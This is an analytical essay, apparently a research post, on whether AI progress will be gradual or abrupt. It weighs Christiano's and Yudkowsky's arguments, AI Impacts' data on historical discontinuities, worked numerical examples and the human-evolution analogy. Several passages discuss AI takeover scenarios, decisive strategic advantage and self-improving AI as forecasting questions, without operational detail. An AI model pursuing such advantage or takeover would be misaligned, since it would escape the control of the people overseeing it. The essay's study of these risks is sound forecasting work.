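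Yudkowsky granted, for the sake of argument, that progress might be smooth relative to spending, but he and Christiano would still draw different lessons from that. Christiano's reassurance about AGI would then rest on the claim that many rivals will already be spending heavily on the right thing when it arrives, so that nobody can repeat what DeepMind did with AlphaGo. Yudkowsky doubted this because companies were investing billions in better software when AlphaGo appeared, yet no other team of about 15 people with that kind of corporate hardware was building a system like it. Whether DeepMind had many rivals depends on whether one counts spending on software, on AI or on Go.

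Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view and expect more abrupt progress if research spending jumped to a trillion dollars in a single year, having never before exceeded 100 billion. Measuring spending could therefore settle part of their dispute, provided they agreed on which spending to count.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also agreed that Elo becomes a poor measure far above human level, where a few programs mostly play one another. Christiano would have preferred to choose cases by how much money was at stake, which he saw as the only general way to find things people care about. This would also avoid arguments over whether computer Go had ever been a serious competition when its leading program, Zen, was mostly one programmer's work.

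### Which kinds of metric jumped

Grace sorted the metrics by what they measure. A "feature" is a desirable quality that isn't the main point of the activity, such as a ship's size. A "performance proxy" comes close to the main point, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. A "value proxy" tries to include the costs as well, such as the real price of books. She also separated products that people use from technical measures of basic physical quantities and from measures of whole industries or societies. The results, from AI Impacts, are lopsided:

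| Kind of metric | Trends | Discontinuities of 10 years or more | Average per trend | Discontinuities of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 32 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |

Grace concluded that features jump more often than overall performance, and products more often than technical measures. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, suggests one reason. Its shells rose about 25 miles, while the previous record the group knew of was about one mile. But the gun was inaccurate, its shells carried little explosive, and its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Perhaps engineers could have built such a gun much earlier, but nobody wanted one. If so, the altitude record reflects what armies wanted more than the state of the art.

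This supports the idea that the things people care about improve smoothly, but only weakly. Only three of the metrics were value proxies. None of the three had a discontinuity, but Grace warned that these were also the hardest trends to measure, so the group could easily have missed some. The total for product features is also less impressive than it looks, because two measures of ship size and four of building height account for at least 37 of the 88 discontinuities.

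Discontinuities were also more common in trends that changed shape. All ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had a discontinuity, while the 20 that kept a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. Some of the recorded jumps may therefore result from fitting the wrong curve, as with the warships.

Fifteen of the 38 trends also had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. If the pattern is real, a jump suggests that more fast progress will follow, though Grace called this a quick observation that somebody should check. Progress can also speed up sharply without a jump. The annual gain in the land speed record rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour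 at around the time jet-propelled cars appeared, with no ten-year discontinuity against the trend across all records.

### How common jumps are

Large, robust discontinuities occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent. AI Impacts described this as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because it had gone looking for jumps. But there is also some downward bias, because it studied many trends over limited periods and didn't count jumps when the earlier record was unclear. It left out the sharp fall in book prices after the invention of printing, for example, because an earlier fall, apparently when paper replaced parchment, had been about as large.

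Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called the discontinuities in 12 of the 50 (24 per cent) "big". He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which gives 4 in 50, or about 8 per cent. AI Impacts had studied eight of the 50 and found large, robust discontinuities in three. That fits his guess, but the sample is far too small to confirm it.

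Sempere relied on his own judgement rather than on a calculation, and suspected that somebody interested in discontinuities would see too many of them. He also asked whether a technology ever jumped in some important respect, whereas AI Impacts asked whether a particular metric did. Anyone can define more metrics for the same technology, so AI Impacts' percentage depends on how many metrics it included and how similar they are.

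The yearly rate is even more sensitive to such choices. AI Impacts found about one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years in an average trend. Sempere got a similar figure when he counted from the first mention of each technology, because people had worked with metals or printing for millennia before anything abrupt happened. When he left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, the average wait for a big discontinuity fell to 88 years, or about 1 per cent a year, among technologies that had one.

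For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30 per cent chance of a large, robust discontinuity at some point, though he said he hadn't reached this figure in a principled way. The historical record is little help with the adjustment, because only two of AI Impacts' 38 trends concern AI, the ratings of chess programs and the error rate in an image-labelling contest. The neural network AlexNet made a celebrated advance in that contest in 2012, but it was only a few years ahead of trend, and AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

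## What the 2018 arguments say will be continuous

In 2018, Christiano named several quantities he expected to rise without a large jump, while AI Impacts named a family of metrics without choosing one.

### The two premises of "Takeoff speeds"

The argument in Christiano's essay has two separate premises. The first is that a slightly worse AI will probably come before an incredibly intelligent one. The second is that the slightly worse AI would bring economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. Christiano expected that before any AI can make the world economy grow by 100 per cent a year, a weaker one will make it grow by something like 50 per cent, probably years earlier.

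In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that this reasoning seems to have a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

The exception, nuclear weapons, shows that the premises have to hold at every step from the most powerful AI back to the systems people already use, because a single missing step is enough for a jump. A bomb with half the yield of Fat Man would have been almost as terrible, so the effects premise holds between one nuclear bomb and a slightly less powerful one. It fails between the best chemical explosive and the crudest nuclear weapon, because no weapon came between them.

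The steps also have to take long enough. Suppose each system has 80 per cent of the effect of its successor. The system ten steps before the last then has about 11 per cent of the last one's effect. Growing from there to the full effect takes a decade if a new system appears every year, but only ten weeks if one appears every week. In their 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about this in the case of self-improving AI. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano was assuming "before" meant five years before, when it could just as well mean five days.

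Christiano gave a reason to expect a longer gap. He argued that if someone can raise enough money to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth it for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that merely transforms the world, since they would have had six months of absurd profits. This assumes that half the money buys a system with a large fraction of the effect, which is the effects premise again.

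### Slightly worse at what?

The phrase "slightly worse" can mean two things, and the argument only works if both premises use it in the same sense. If it means that the earlier AI lacks a few of the later one's ideas or components, the precursor premise is nearly always true, but the effects premise is a bold claim. If it means that the earlier AI has a slightly smaller effect on the world, the effects premise is true by definition, but the precursor premise is a bold claim.

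Yudkowsky took Christiano to be relying on the first sense. He thought much of the essay encouraged the false intuition that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology should have at least 10 per cent of the impact. He asked which earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, and which cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He thought that, as with AlphaGo, the premise about precursors can come true in a way that has no bearing on the conclusion.

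This is a good objection to anyone who infers similar effects from similar parts. It is a weaker objection to the essay. Growth and military capability are both effects, and Christiano expects them to rise gradually because designers will be trying to make early systems as useful as they can. Yudkowsky's examples also depend on comparing single companies. He conceded that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their crowning technology, even when no firm had 90 per cent of Amazon's website and a tenth of its value. But he didn't think this helped, because he expected AI's crowning technology to kill everyone anyway.

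### Four candidate quantities

Christiano answered several arguments for a sudden takeoff by saying that something intermediate would come first. To the objection that AGI will spread much faster than current AI, he replied that a cruder AGI would take an intermediate time to deploy. Others feared a jump when a developer scales up a trained model, but he expected somebody to have trained a cruder model first. He also thought that people will be adding only modestly to a process's output by the time they drop out of it, so removing them won't suddenly clear a bottleneck. These replies concern deployment time, the ability of trained models, and the human share of output, and progress could be gradual in one of these without being gradual in the others.

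Four quantities have a better claim to be the one he meant.

| Quantity | Where Christiano relies on it | What could still jump |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Designers will optimise it, so he expects it to rise smoothly | Abilities that designers aren't trying to improve |
| World output | His test with four-year and one-year doublings | Effects that don't pass through the economy |
| Military capability | A slightly worse AI would bring capabilities almost as great | The balance between rivals, if only one of them has the AI |
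| The best available trade-offs between abilities | A reader's summary, which he accepted | The abilities of the particular system that people choose to build |

Christiano introduced usefulness to explain why the rapid rise of humans doesn't tell us much about AI. He argued that evolution was not selecting for the things humans turned out to be so good at. He wrote that features of a technology that nobody is optimising "change rapidly all the time", but people will optimise AI for usefulness, so progress in usefulness "is much more likely to be linear". "Linear" here is most sensibly read as "without large jumps", because the same essay expects growth to accelerate hyperbolically.

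This is the essay's clearest statement of which quantity should be smooth and why, and it explicitly allows jumps in other quantities. However, usefulness has no unit, and it depends on who is using the system. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* restates the passage more broadly, as a claim that people will continually optimise for whatever makes AI systems more capable. For example, an AI might become very good at finding flaws in other people's software even though no customer asked for this. The system would be more capable, but its designers weren't aiming at this ability, so Christiano's argument gives no reason to expect it to grow smoothly.

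The only numerical test Christiano proposed is about economic growth. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* therefore treats his view separately from "continuous takeoff", which it defines by extrapolation from past progress. But he also called world output a good "barometer" for other transformative effects, including large military advantages. If he meant that output tracks these effects, his forecast is about AI's effects in general, and output is a way to check it.

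Yudkowsky pointed out that Christiano's essay "was written about GDP". He expected Christiano's defenders to reply that they don't care much about GDP and would happily leave it out. He thought they should instead start to doubt the whole approach of looking for smooth impacts over smoothly passing time. Christiano's word "barometer" gives the defenders some support, since it shows that he hadn't confused output with everything that matters. But they still have to show that military and other effects move with output. If those effects don't, a correct forecast of output would be little help in predicting the rest.

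**Military capability.** The effects premise explicitly includes military capabilities alongside growth. Christiano also applied his argument about money to them. He argued that if an AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, somebody else could have spent less, earlier, to gain a pretty large military advantage and used it to take the owner's assets. Yudkowsky answered that this assumes everybody can easily control the most powerful AI they can build, and that no developer has a lead like DeepMind's.

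An AI's military capability is different from the advantage it gives, which depends on what everybody else has. Christiano thought that an AI comparable to a chimpanzee, but optimised for usefulness, would almost certainly be enough for a decisive strategic advantage if somebody introduced it to the world of 2018. He didn't expect that to happen, because by the time anyone could build such a system, others would have systems nearly as good. The effects premise is about capability, so using it to forecast advantage also requires an assumption about how far behind the rivals are.

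A forum reader summarized Christiano's essay as saying that the Pareto boundary of AI designs will probably grow slowly and continuously. This boundary is the set of designs that nobody can improve in one quality without making them worse in another. According to the reader, researchers will try to make AI as useful as possible, which means trading some qualities against others, such as universality (roughly, the ability to learn anything) against speed. Christiano replied that the summary was accurate.

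An invented example shows how this differs from the claim about usefulness. Suppose that a system's usefulness is its breadth multiplied by its speed. Developers can build a specialist with a breadth of 2 and a speed of 50, or a generalist with a breadth of 10 and a speed of 9. They build the specialist, because its usefulness is 100 and the generalist's is 90. A year later, the specialist's speed could be 52 and the generalist's 11. The generalist would then be more useful, at 110 to 104, so developers would switch to it. The usefulness of the best system would have risen by only 10 per cent, while its breadth would have risen fivefold and its speed would have dropped from 50 to 11. Anyone tracking breadth would report a breakthrough, although neither design had changed much.

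If the boundary moves without jumps and usefulness depends continuously on the qualities, then the highest attainable usefulness has no jumps either. For any design that becomes possible next week, a nearly identical one is possible today, and it is nearly as useful. The most useful design can still change abruptly. But usefulness does not depend continuously on the qualities where there is a threshold, as with self-driving cars. So the summary that Christiano accepted is about what designers can build, and it doesn't by itself establish the effects premise.

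Christiano argues that usefulness will be continuous, and he is willing to be tested on world output. He expects military capability to follow. The conclusion that matters to him is that the world will already be transformed before the strongest systems arrive. That conclusion is about effects in general, so smooth progress on a technical measure would not be enough to establish it.

### AI Impacts' family of metrics

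AI Impacts wrote that discontinuities of more than about ten years seem to be rare on "natural and desirable metrics". In a footnote, the group explained which metrics it meant to leave out. It expected jumps in convoluted metrics designed to capture a jump, and in metrics loaded with irrelevant details. For example, the distance people can travel per dollar should be more discontinuous for a Xootr scooter than for any scooter, and more discontinuous for any scooter than for any means of transport. The group also left out things that nobody is trying to achieve, such as the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which might rise suddenly if a rich person took an interest.

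The scooter example suggests preferring the broader metric. The marshmallow exclusion is harder to justify. One of the group's reasons for it was that the number of unicorns would not have jumped if anybody had cared about it. This assumes that attention makes progress smooth, which is part of what the group was trying to find out. Anyone who excludes a jump because nobody cared about the metric can't then count the smoothness of the remaining metrics as independent evidence.

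The exclusion came up again with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned to play several board games. Some people had told the group that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in the ability to play a variety of games with one system. The group replied that it was unclear whether enough people had been interested in that ability to put effort into it, and said that it hadn't investigated. Companies now compete over the generality of their AI systems, but a sceptic in 2018 could reasonably have excluded generality as something too few people were working on.

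At that time the group had verified only about five large discontinuities, though it knew of other likely cases. Its finished collection has many more, so the claim that they are rare now depends mainly on how few occur per century.

Even if jumps are rare on each metric, they may not be rare overall. Suppose each of the twenty metrics that matter has a 5 per cent chance of a large jump around the development of AGI. If the metrics were independent, the chance of at least one jump would be about 64 per cent. They surely aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5 per cent. This affects what the group can conclude, because it worried about discontinuity "by some measure", while its evidence is about how often a particular measure jumps.

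AI Impacts and Christiano would also disagree about some cases where they use the same metric. Suppose world output grows by 3 per cent a year for 46 years, doubles over the next four, then doubles again in one year. Under Christiano's test this is a slow takeoff, because the four-year doubling comes first. Under AI Impacts' formula, with one exponential trend for the first fifty years, it is a discontinuity of about 16 years, because average growth is about 4.2 per cent a year, at which a doubling takes nearly 17 years, and the last one took one year. (On a hyperbolic trend the discontinuity would be much smaller.) Christiano asks whether the world spends long enough at the intermediate levels of growth, whereas AI Impacts asks how far the last step is from the past trend.

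AI Impacts believed that it had a stronger theoretical reason to expect smooth progress in things people care about directly, such as economic value, than in technical measures. This view is close to Christiano's claim about usefulness. The reasoning doesn't extend so easily to military capability. When AI Impacts set out the argument about boats and islands, it gave economic value and the ability to take over the world as examples of what might change suddenly. Its reply is about what buyers will pay for and what it costs sellers to produce, which covers economic value much better than the ability to take over the world.

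### The vertical axis in 2021

Three years later, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find out what they disagreed about. Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in any given domain until its output was comparable to that of humans. He estimated the time from that point to takeoff by how long AI would take to double its impact, which he thought would be about a year rather than weeks.

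Christiano added that growth would speed up rather quickly when AI overtakes humans, because total output is the sum of a human part and a faster-growing AI part. Suppose that human output starts at 100 and grows by 3 per cent a year, while AI output starts at 1 and doubles every year. Total output grows by 4 per cent in the first year, 10 per cent in the fourth, 37 per cent in the seventh, when AI overtakes humans, and 80 per cent in the tenth, although both parts stay on trend throughout. If AI output doubled every week instead, total output would go through much the same values in ten weeks. A smooth rise in usefulness therefore gives the years of warning he described only if the doubling time is long.

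He also identified a condition that the 2018 premises leave implicit. He said models improve fairly smoothly with each doubling of scale or year of research, so whether there is a discontinuity depends mainly on when somebody builds the first version. If they build it before it would be a really big deal, its importance grows gradually, but if they build it afterwards, its effect arrives all at once. He thought developers build the first version somewhat before that point. His example was Codex, which he considered a radically better demonstration than earlier coding assistants but still not useful.

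Christiano then proposed looking for the point when AI makes "(humans+AI)" twice as good at further AI progress. The next doubling might take six months, the one after that three, and so on. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, all the later ones would happen within twelve months of the first. Yudkowsky asked whether an old-fashioned program that helped to lay out a chip would count, if the chip let researchers write a paper in one month instead of two. He also asked whether journal editors would have to get faster. Christiano said he meant the output of the entire field, with whatever bottlenecks exist in practice. He accepted that if human gatekeepers held everything up, the doubling might never happen and he would have been wrong. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people would not or could not use AI in AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then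 one day became willing.

Given that concession, the effects premise holds only if the systems improve gradually and people put each one to work as it becomes available.

When Christiano asked whether one could at least measure how fast human researchers improve their systems, Yudkowsky said "obviously not" and asked "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" He had a rough feeling that progress had been faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but couldn't say what it was that had been faster. Christiano suggested two ways to measure it:

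- Choose a task and track how much compute it takes. New tasks usually need a lot at first, and the amount falls as the technology improves.
- Hold the resources fixed and track the quality of the output in some domain, or the revenue it brings in.

Yudkowsky thought the first measure, the compute needed for a task, would be "cool to measure" but saw no obvious relevance to anything important. His doubt is reasonable if the goal is to test the effects premise, since this measure doesn't tell us what the task is worth. But the measure does bear on the precursor premise. Suppose the compute for some task halves every year, and the task costs 1 million dollars today. Three years ago it would have cost 8 million, and anyone who valued it at 10 million had a reason to do it then. When costs fall steadily, expensive early versions are possible well before cheap ones, so somebody could build a slightly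 worse AI first.

Output quality at fixed resources is close to what Christiano called usefulness in 2018, and revenue is closer still, because it measures what people will pay. But holding resources fixed changes the claim, because the 2018 conclusion was about progress over calendar time, which a jump in spending can speed up. Christiano addressed this with what he called a separate prediction, that people will spend enormous sums on all the relevant technologies. He guessed that spending was about a billion dollars a year in 2021 and expected it to rise until skilled labour was the main limit.

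The speed of AI research matches the 2018 text less closely. It is an effect of AI, as the second premise requires, but only on one small sector. AI research could become twice as fast while world output hardly changed, and the economic and research tests would then give different dates for the start of takeoff. The participant who commented on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* expected this kind of split. Compute, output at fixed resources and research speed all fail to track military capability, which was half of the effects premise.

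Later in the conversation, Christiano explained what he meant by things getting "crazy": Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, a massive expansion of semiconductor manufacturing, and soaring valuations of AI companies that would finance research costing a significant fraction of world output. He thought about $100 billion a year went to hardware research and closer to $10 billion to AI research, and he was betting on trillions. Yudkowsky replied that Tesla and Bitcoin had also soared in value without much effect on housing or steel production. He described a world where things feel crazy inside the AI field and everything ends less than four years later, well before the economy doubles. Christiano answered that they would need to be really careful about what "crazy" means. Almost everything on Christiano's list is a sign of investment in AI, which can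 grow for years on investors' expectations before the weaker systems have much effect on growth or military capability.

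## Whether effort makes valued quantities smoother

Christiano and AI Impacts both expect smooth progress in the things people value, for much the same reason, which is that people work on those things. If a small improvement would bring a huge reward, somebody will pay for it early, while it is still expensive. The high cost then cancels much of the benefit, even if the technology has improved abruptly.

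### The 500 m/s gun

AI Impacts illustrated this with guns. Suppose a gun is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel at just over 500 metres per second than at just under, and extra speed otherwise matters little. If today's guns reach 100 m/s, makers will try to develop a 500 m/s gun even if it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce, because buyers will pay that much. Once they succeed, buyers get a far better gun at a far higher price, so neither side sees a huge jump in value for money, even though the speed of the best gun has risen fivefold.

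In an invented example, an ordinary gun costs $80 to make and is worth $100 to its user. A 500 m/s gun is worth $10,000. It would cost $1,024,000 to make today, but that cost halves every year. Ordinary guns have been gaining 10 m/s a year and reach 100 m/s in year 6.

| Year | Cost of a 500 m/s gun | Speed of the best gun worth making | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $16,000 | 100 m/s | 1.25 |
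| 7 | $8,000 | 500 m/s | 1.25 |
| 8 | $4,000 | 500 m/s | 2.5 |
| 9 | $2,000 | 500 m/s | 5 |
| 10 | $1,000 | 500 m/s | 10 |

In year 7, speed has a discontinuity of 39 years while benefit per dollar doesn't change. Benefit per dollar takes nearly seven more years to rise a hundredfold. Because of effort, the jump in speed becomes a change in the growth rate of benefit per dollar, which was flat before year 7 and doubles every year after it.

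Benefit per dollar is only one way to measure value. For example, an army of 1,000 soldiers who can each use one gun could spend a fixed budget of $80,000 on 1,000 ordinary guns or, in year 7, on ten fast ones. Either purchase would be worth $100,000. But if the army could raise its budget to $8 million, it could give every soldier a fast gun, and the total benefit would jump to $10 million in a year. Value for money is the same in both cases, but the army's enemies would care more about the total benefit.

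AI Impacts called this a theoretical argument and didn't know how well supported it was, apart from the case of nuclear weapons, whose explosive power jumped relative to their weight but not obviously relative to their cost. Christiano later said, as a rough guide, that he is surprised when research produces something worth far more than the research cost, but not when a project singled out for its success returns ten times its cost.

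### What has to be true of the gun makers

The example works because the makers know about the threshold, can reach it by spending more, face rivals, and collect most of the fast gun's value, but none of these conditions is guaranteed.

Suppose nobody knows that 500 m/s matters. Makers then have no reason to pay extra for it, so they will reach that speed only when a fast gun costs about as much as an ordinary one. With the prices above, this happens in year 14, when a fast gun costs $62.50. Benefit per dollar then jumps from 1.25 to 160, because nobody paid to reach that speed earlier.

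Knowing about the threshold isn't enough to make progress smooth if success is a gamble. Suppose 100 teams each spend $1 million on a 1 per cent chance of an invention worth $100 million. On average they get back what they spend, so no investor has overlooked a bargain. But if one team succeeds, it earns a hundred times what it spent, and the invention arrives all at once. A critic of Christiano's model argued in an online discussion that the expected value of AI progress can rise smoothly while actual progress does not. Another participant had defended the model against the example of successful start-ups by saying that you have to count the failures too. That is a good reply if the question is whether investors behave sensibly, but it doesn't make the successes less abrupt.

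It must also be possible to buy the improvement early. If a fast gun is impossible at any price until a chemist discovers a new propellant in year 14, the result is the same as if nobody had known about the threshold. Yudkowsky thinks AI may be like this, and compared it to a system that only starts working after somebody tells its builders about a missing training technique. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he didn't expect it to happen to the best system in the field, because its builders will already have found the easy improvements. Whether he is right depends on whether any large and simple improvement remains for the leaders to find, which is hard to know in advance.

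Laws can have a similar effect. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is worth little when most of the delay is in getting permission to sell the vaccine. If he is right about most industries, developers of moderately good AI earn little, and the reward comes only when a system is powerful enough to get around the rules. Christiano thought this unlikely to hold worldwide, since some governments would allow the factories, solar panels and robots that such systems could help build.

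If only one maker knows how to build the fast gun, it can wait until the cost has dropped to $80 and still charge $8,000. Buyers see no jump, because their benefit per dollar is still 1.25, but the maker now earns $7,920 on each gun. With rivals, somebody would probably have sold a fast gun years earlier at a lower profit. But it isn't always clear who counts as a rival, as with DeepMind and Go. When the Wright brothers were working on their aeroplane, few people were trying to build heavier-than-air machines, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships are included. Someone explaining a jump afterwards can therefore define the field so narrowly that it seems uncrowded.

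Finally, the makers have to collect the gains. If they can charge only 5 per cent of what the fast gun is worth to its user, they won't build it until it costs $500, in year 11, and benefit per dollar will then jump from 1.25 to 20. Book production before the printing press may be a real case of too little effort. One forum participant estimated that scribes made about 50,000 manuscripts a year, using some 25,000 person-years of labour, and presumed that far less work went into improving the process. He compared this with machine translation, where research spending is tiny next to the translation market. He didn't say why the effort is so low in such cases, but one possible reason is that inventors expect to keep only a small share of the savings.

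With AI, as with other software, most of the cost comes before the first copy. A program that costs $8 million to develop and is worth $10 million over its lifetime earns an ordinary return, but the developer spends the money over several years, while the benefits begin on the day of release. The development cost explains why nobody released the program sooner, but it doesn't make the effects on everyone else more gradual.

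### Evolution was aiming at something else

Human evolution is the most famous apparent exception to smooth progress. Humans split from chimpanzees only a few million years ago and then became far more capable, very quickly by the standards of earlier evolution. If small changes to the brain caused that jump, small improvements to an AI might cause a similar one.

Christiano's explanation is that evolution wasn't selecting for the abilities in which humans pulled ahead. Chimpanzees don't survive by doing science, inventing technology or accumulating culture, so selection did little to improve these skills in them. Simple changes might have made them much better at all three, and it isn't surprising that evolution hadn't made those changes. Evolution could progress smoothly on the traits it was selecting for and still move very fast on others.

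One could object that evolution selects for fitness, and that taking over the planet has greatly increased human fitness. Christiano replied that evolution can't foresee which skills will matter to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain almost nothing by passing knowledge on, although the group gains enormously. In the terms of the gun example, evolution could neither foresee the threshold nor benefit from crossing it. AI developers can do both to some extent, so the leap in human evolution may be weak evidence about AI.

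AI Impacts made a similar argument and further concluded that selecting directly for human-like success should be able to produce agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. The group also doubted that individual intelligence explains the whole gap between humans and chimpanzees. Groups of humans may have become more successful because language let them share discoveries.

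A participant in a related discussion gave the example of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra after years of physics. She will learn it much faster than a typical beginner, so a graph of her ability in algebra would show a sudden leap, though her progress in physics was steady. The leap appears because she hadn't been trying to learn algebra before.

Christiano also made the point in terms of probability. Suppose a leap like ours was certain if intelligence is naturally abrupt. If it isn't, suppose the leap still had probability *p*, because evolution was selecting for other things. Seeing the leap then multiplies the odds in favour of abruptness by 1/*p*. Someone who gave abruptness a 20 per cent chance should raise that to about 33 per cent if *p* is one half, but to about 83 per cent if *p* is one twentieth. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely such a leap was under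 Christiano's explanation. Yudkowsky distrusts theories that explain away the few contrary cases, and thinks their prior probabilities are often not very high.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's general objection is strongest here. He argues that a precursor with 95 per cent of a technology need not have 10 per cent of its effect. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of our effect on the environment.

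He also thinks Christiano's explanation doesn't address the most important fact. Natural selection got from an ape to a human by adding a modest number of genes at a time. The brain it selected for chipping hand-axes and outwitting other humans could also build nuclear power stations. So some small design changes open up many abilities at once, whatever the process that found them was optimizing for. Somebody building AI could find one too.

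Yudkowsky compared AI that improves itself to a nuclear reactor. If each neutron in a reactor leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out. If it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows until something stops it. After 10,000 generations, the first reactor has about 0.005 per cent of its original neutrons and the second has about 22,000 times as many as it started with. He pointed out that an almost critical reactor existed an hour before the first critical one, but it was of little use as a power source. Foresight and money wouldn't have done much to smooth this jump in usefulness, because a reaction can't be partly self-sustaining.

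Christiano argued that if some AI could go from ordinary to overwhelming in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and would already have done so. His argument is reasonable if feedback gets stronger in small steps and people use each system as it becomes available. It doesn't rule out a long period in which the feedback is just too weak to sustain itself.

The leap in human evolution shows that a small change in design can have an enormous effect on something the process wasn't selecting for. But evolution ran only once, so we can't see what would have happened if it had selected for technology from the start.

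### Ngo's assessment

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's explanation. He asked whether simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their AIs. He put the probability of a yes at 50 per cent for the first question and 30 per cent for the second, but warned that such things are very hard to pin down.

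He then considered three reasons why other species lack advanced culture. He gave 45 per cent to the one that best fits Christiano's view, that evolution doesn't select for cultural skills directly. He gave 40 per cent to the idea that these skills aren't much use to an animal without near-human abilities in other respects, and 15 per cent to the idea that they are too complex for such an animal to acquire. The last two make abrupt progress more likely even for someone aiming at the right thing, because a skill could become useful, or possible, only after several others are in place.

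Ngo cites research by Lewis and Laland that supports the second explanation. They found that the usefulness of culture rises exponentially with how faithfully animals copy each other. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the skill lasts for ten attempts on average before a copy fails. At 95 per cent it lasts for 20, and at 99 per cent for 100. So if a species got steadily better at copying, the value of its culture would rise sharply as copying neared perfection. A commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. As copying improves, catching fish might become teachable long before house-building does, so the number of shared skills could grow gradually. Ngo thought this was a good point, though he suspected that accurate copying matters more when skills build on one another.

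Ngo also doubted that AI developers can avoid oversights like evolution's. For instance, AI researchers dismissed the potential of neural networks after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*. He suspected that nobody would have predicted the huge benefits of cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it.

Overlooking an idea may lead to a larger jump in AI than in other fields because computing power keeps growing until researchers find it. Suppose a system's performance is the square root of its compute, and a new idea makes performance equal to compute. If researchers find the idea when they have 16 units of compute, performance goes from 4 to 16. If they find it when they have 1,024 units, performance goes from 32 to 1,024. If compute doubles every year, the first jump equals four years of progress under the old method and the second equals ten. In other cases delay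 makes the jump smaller. An idea that saves 16 units of compute is a big advance for someone who has 16 units and a trivial one for someone who has 1,024. Ngo's best guess was that AI used to be closer to the case where delay shrinks the jump and might now be closer to the case where delay enlarges it, but he was very uncertain.

Ngo's other worry was that developers may aim at usefulness without being able to train for it. To build a modern AI system, they choose a task and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system. He thought it wasn't implausible that they would train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the resulting skills generalise, as happened with the language model GPT-3. Training would then be in much the same position as evolution, and useful abilities could appear as suddenly as human ones did.

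Christiano had conceded that something like this often happens within a single training run, but said it doesn't happen to the research community as a whole, which keeps choosing between systems by how useful they are. One of Ngo's commenters agreed, arguing that progress would be continuous even if people were as stupid as evolution at making improvements, as long as they judged AI systems by usefulness. Judging by usefulness explains why developers keep the better systems, but it can't make the next available system only slightly better than the last.

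Ngo offered another reason to expect smooth economic progress. People can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, so it can be valuable without being good at every part of a job, while an animal in the wild has to be competent at everything it needs to survive. This mechanism doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing a threshold. He concluded that Christiano's explanation was plausible but far from fully convincing. His own view had moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff, because the evolutionary analogy is one argument among many.

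Pope rejects the analogy with human evolution for a different reason. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* responds to people who expect an AI's abilities to suddenly outpace its training, as human civilisation outpaced our genes. Pope argues that to reproduce what happened in human evolution, a developer would have to build a second learning process inside the first, give it billions of times more optimisation power and let it run unsupervised. Evolution did this with human brains, and Pope thinks AI developers have no such plans. Someone later asked whether letting a model reason at extreme length about hard problems comes close to meeting his conditions. If it does, such a jump is possible even when developers care a great deal about the result.

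### Narrow and broad metrics

Even if effort doesn't smooth progress on any particular measure, a broad enough measure might still be smooth, because new technologies usually compete with old ones that do the same job.

The amount of a new heating fuel that people burn may shoot up within a few years, even if their ability to heat their homes changes little at first. Suppose the old fuel gives 10 hours of warmth per dollar and improves by 2 per cent a year, while the new one gives 6 hours and improves by 15 per cent a year. The new fuel overtakes the old one between the fourth and fifth years, when the best available figure rises from 10.8 to 12.1 hours. This is a discontinuity of about four and a half years of progress at the old rate. If everybody then switched, the new fuel's market share would go from zero to 100 per cent.

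Christiano expects that new approaches will usually start out worse than existing ones. He thinks that in small fields nobody pays attention to a new approach until it is ahead, but in big fields people notice it and invest heavily well before then. An observer of a big field can therefore plot the performance of both approaches over time and see roughly when the new one will overtake the old. The best available technology does start improving faster at that point, which may matter more to AI forecasters than the small jump in performance.

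Transistors are a possible example. A forum participant cited data from the economist William Nordhaus showing that the cost of computation fell at practically the same rate around 1959 as before, even though the MOSFET, the type of transistor now used in computer chips, was invented that year and looks like a revolution.

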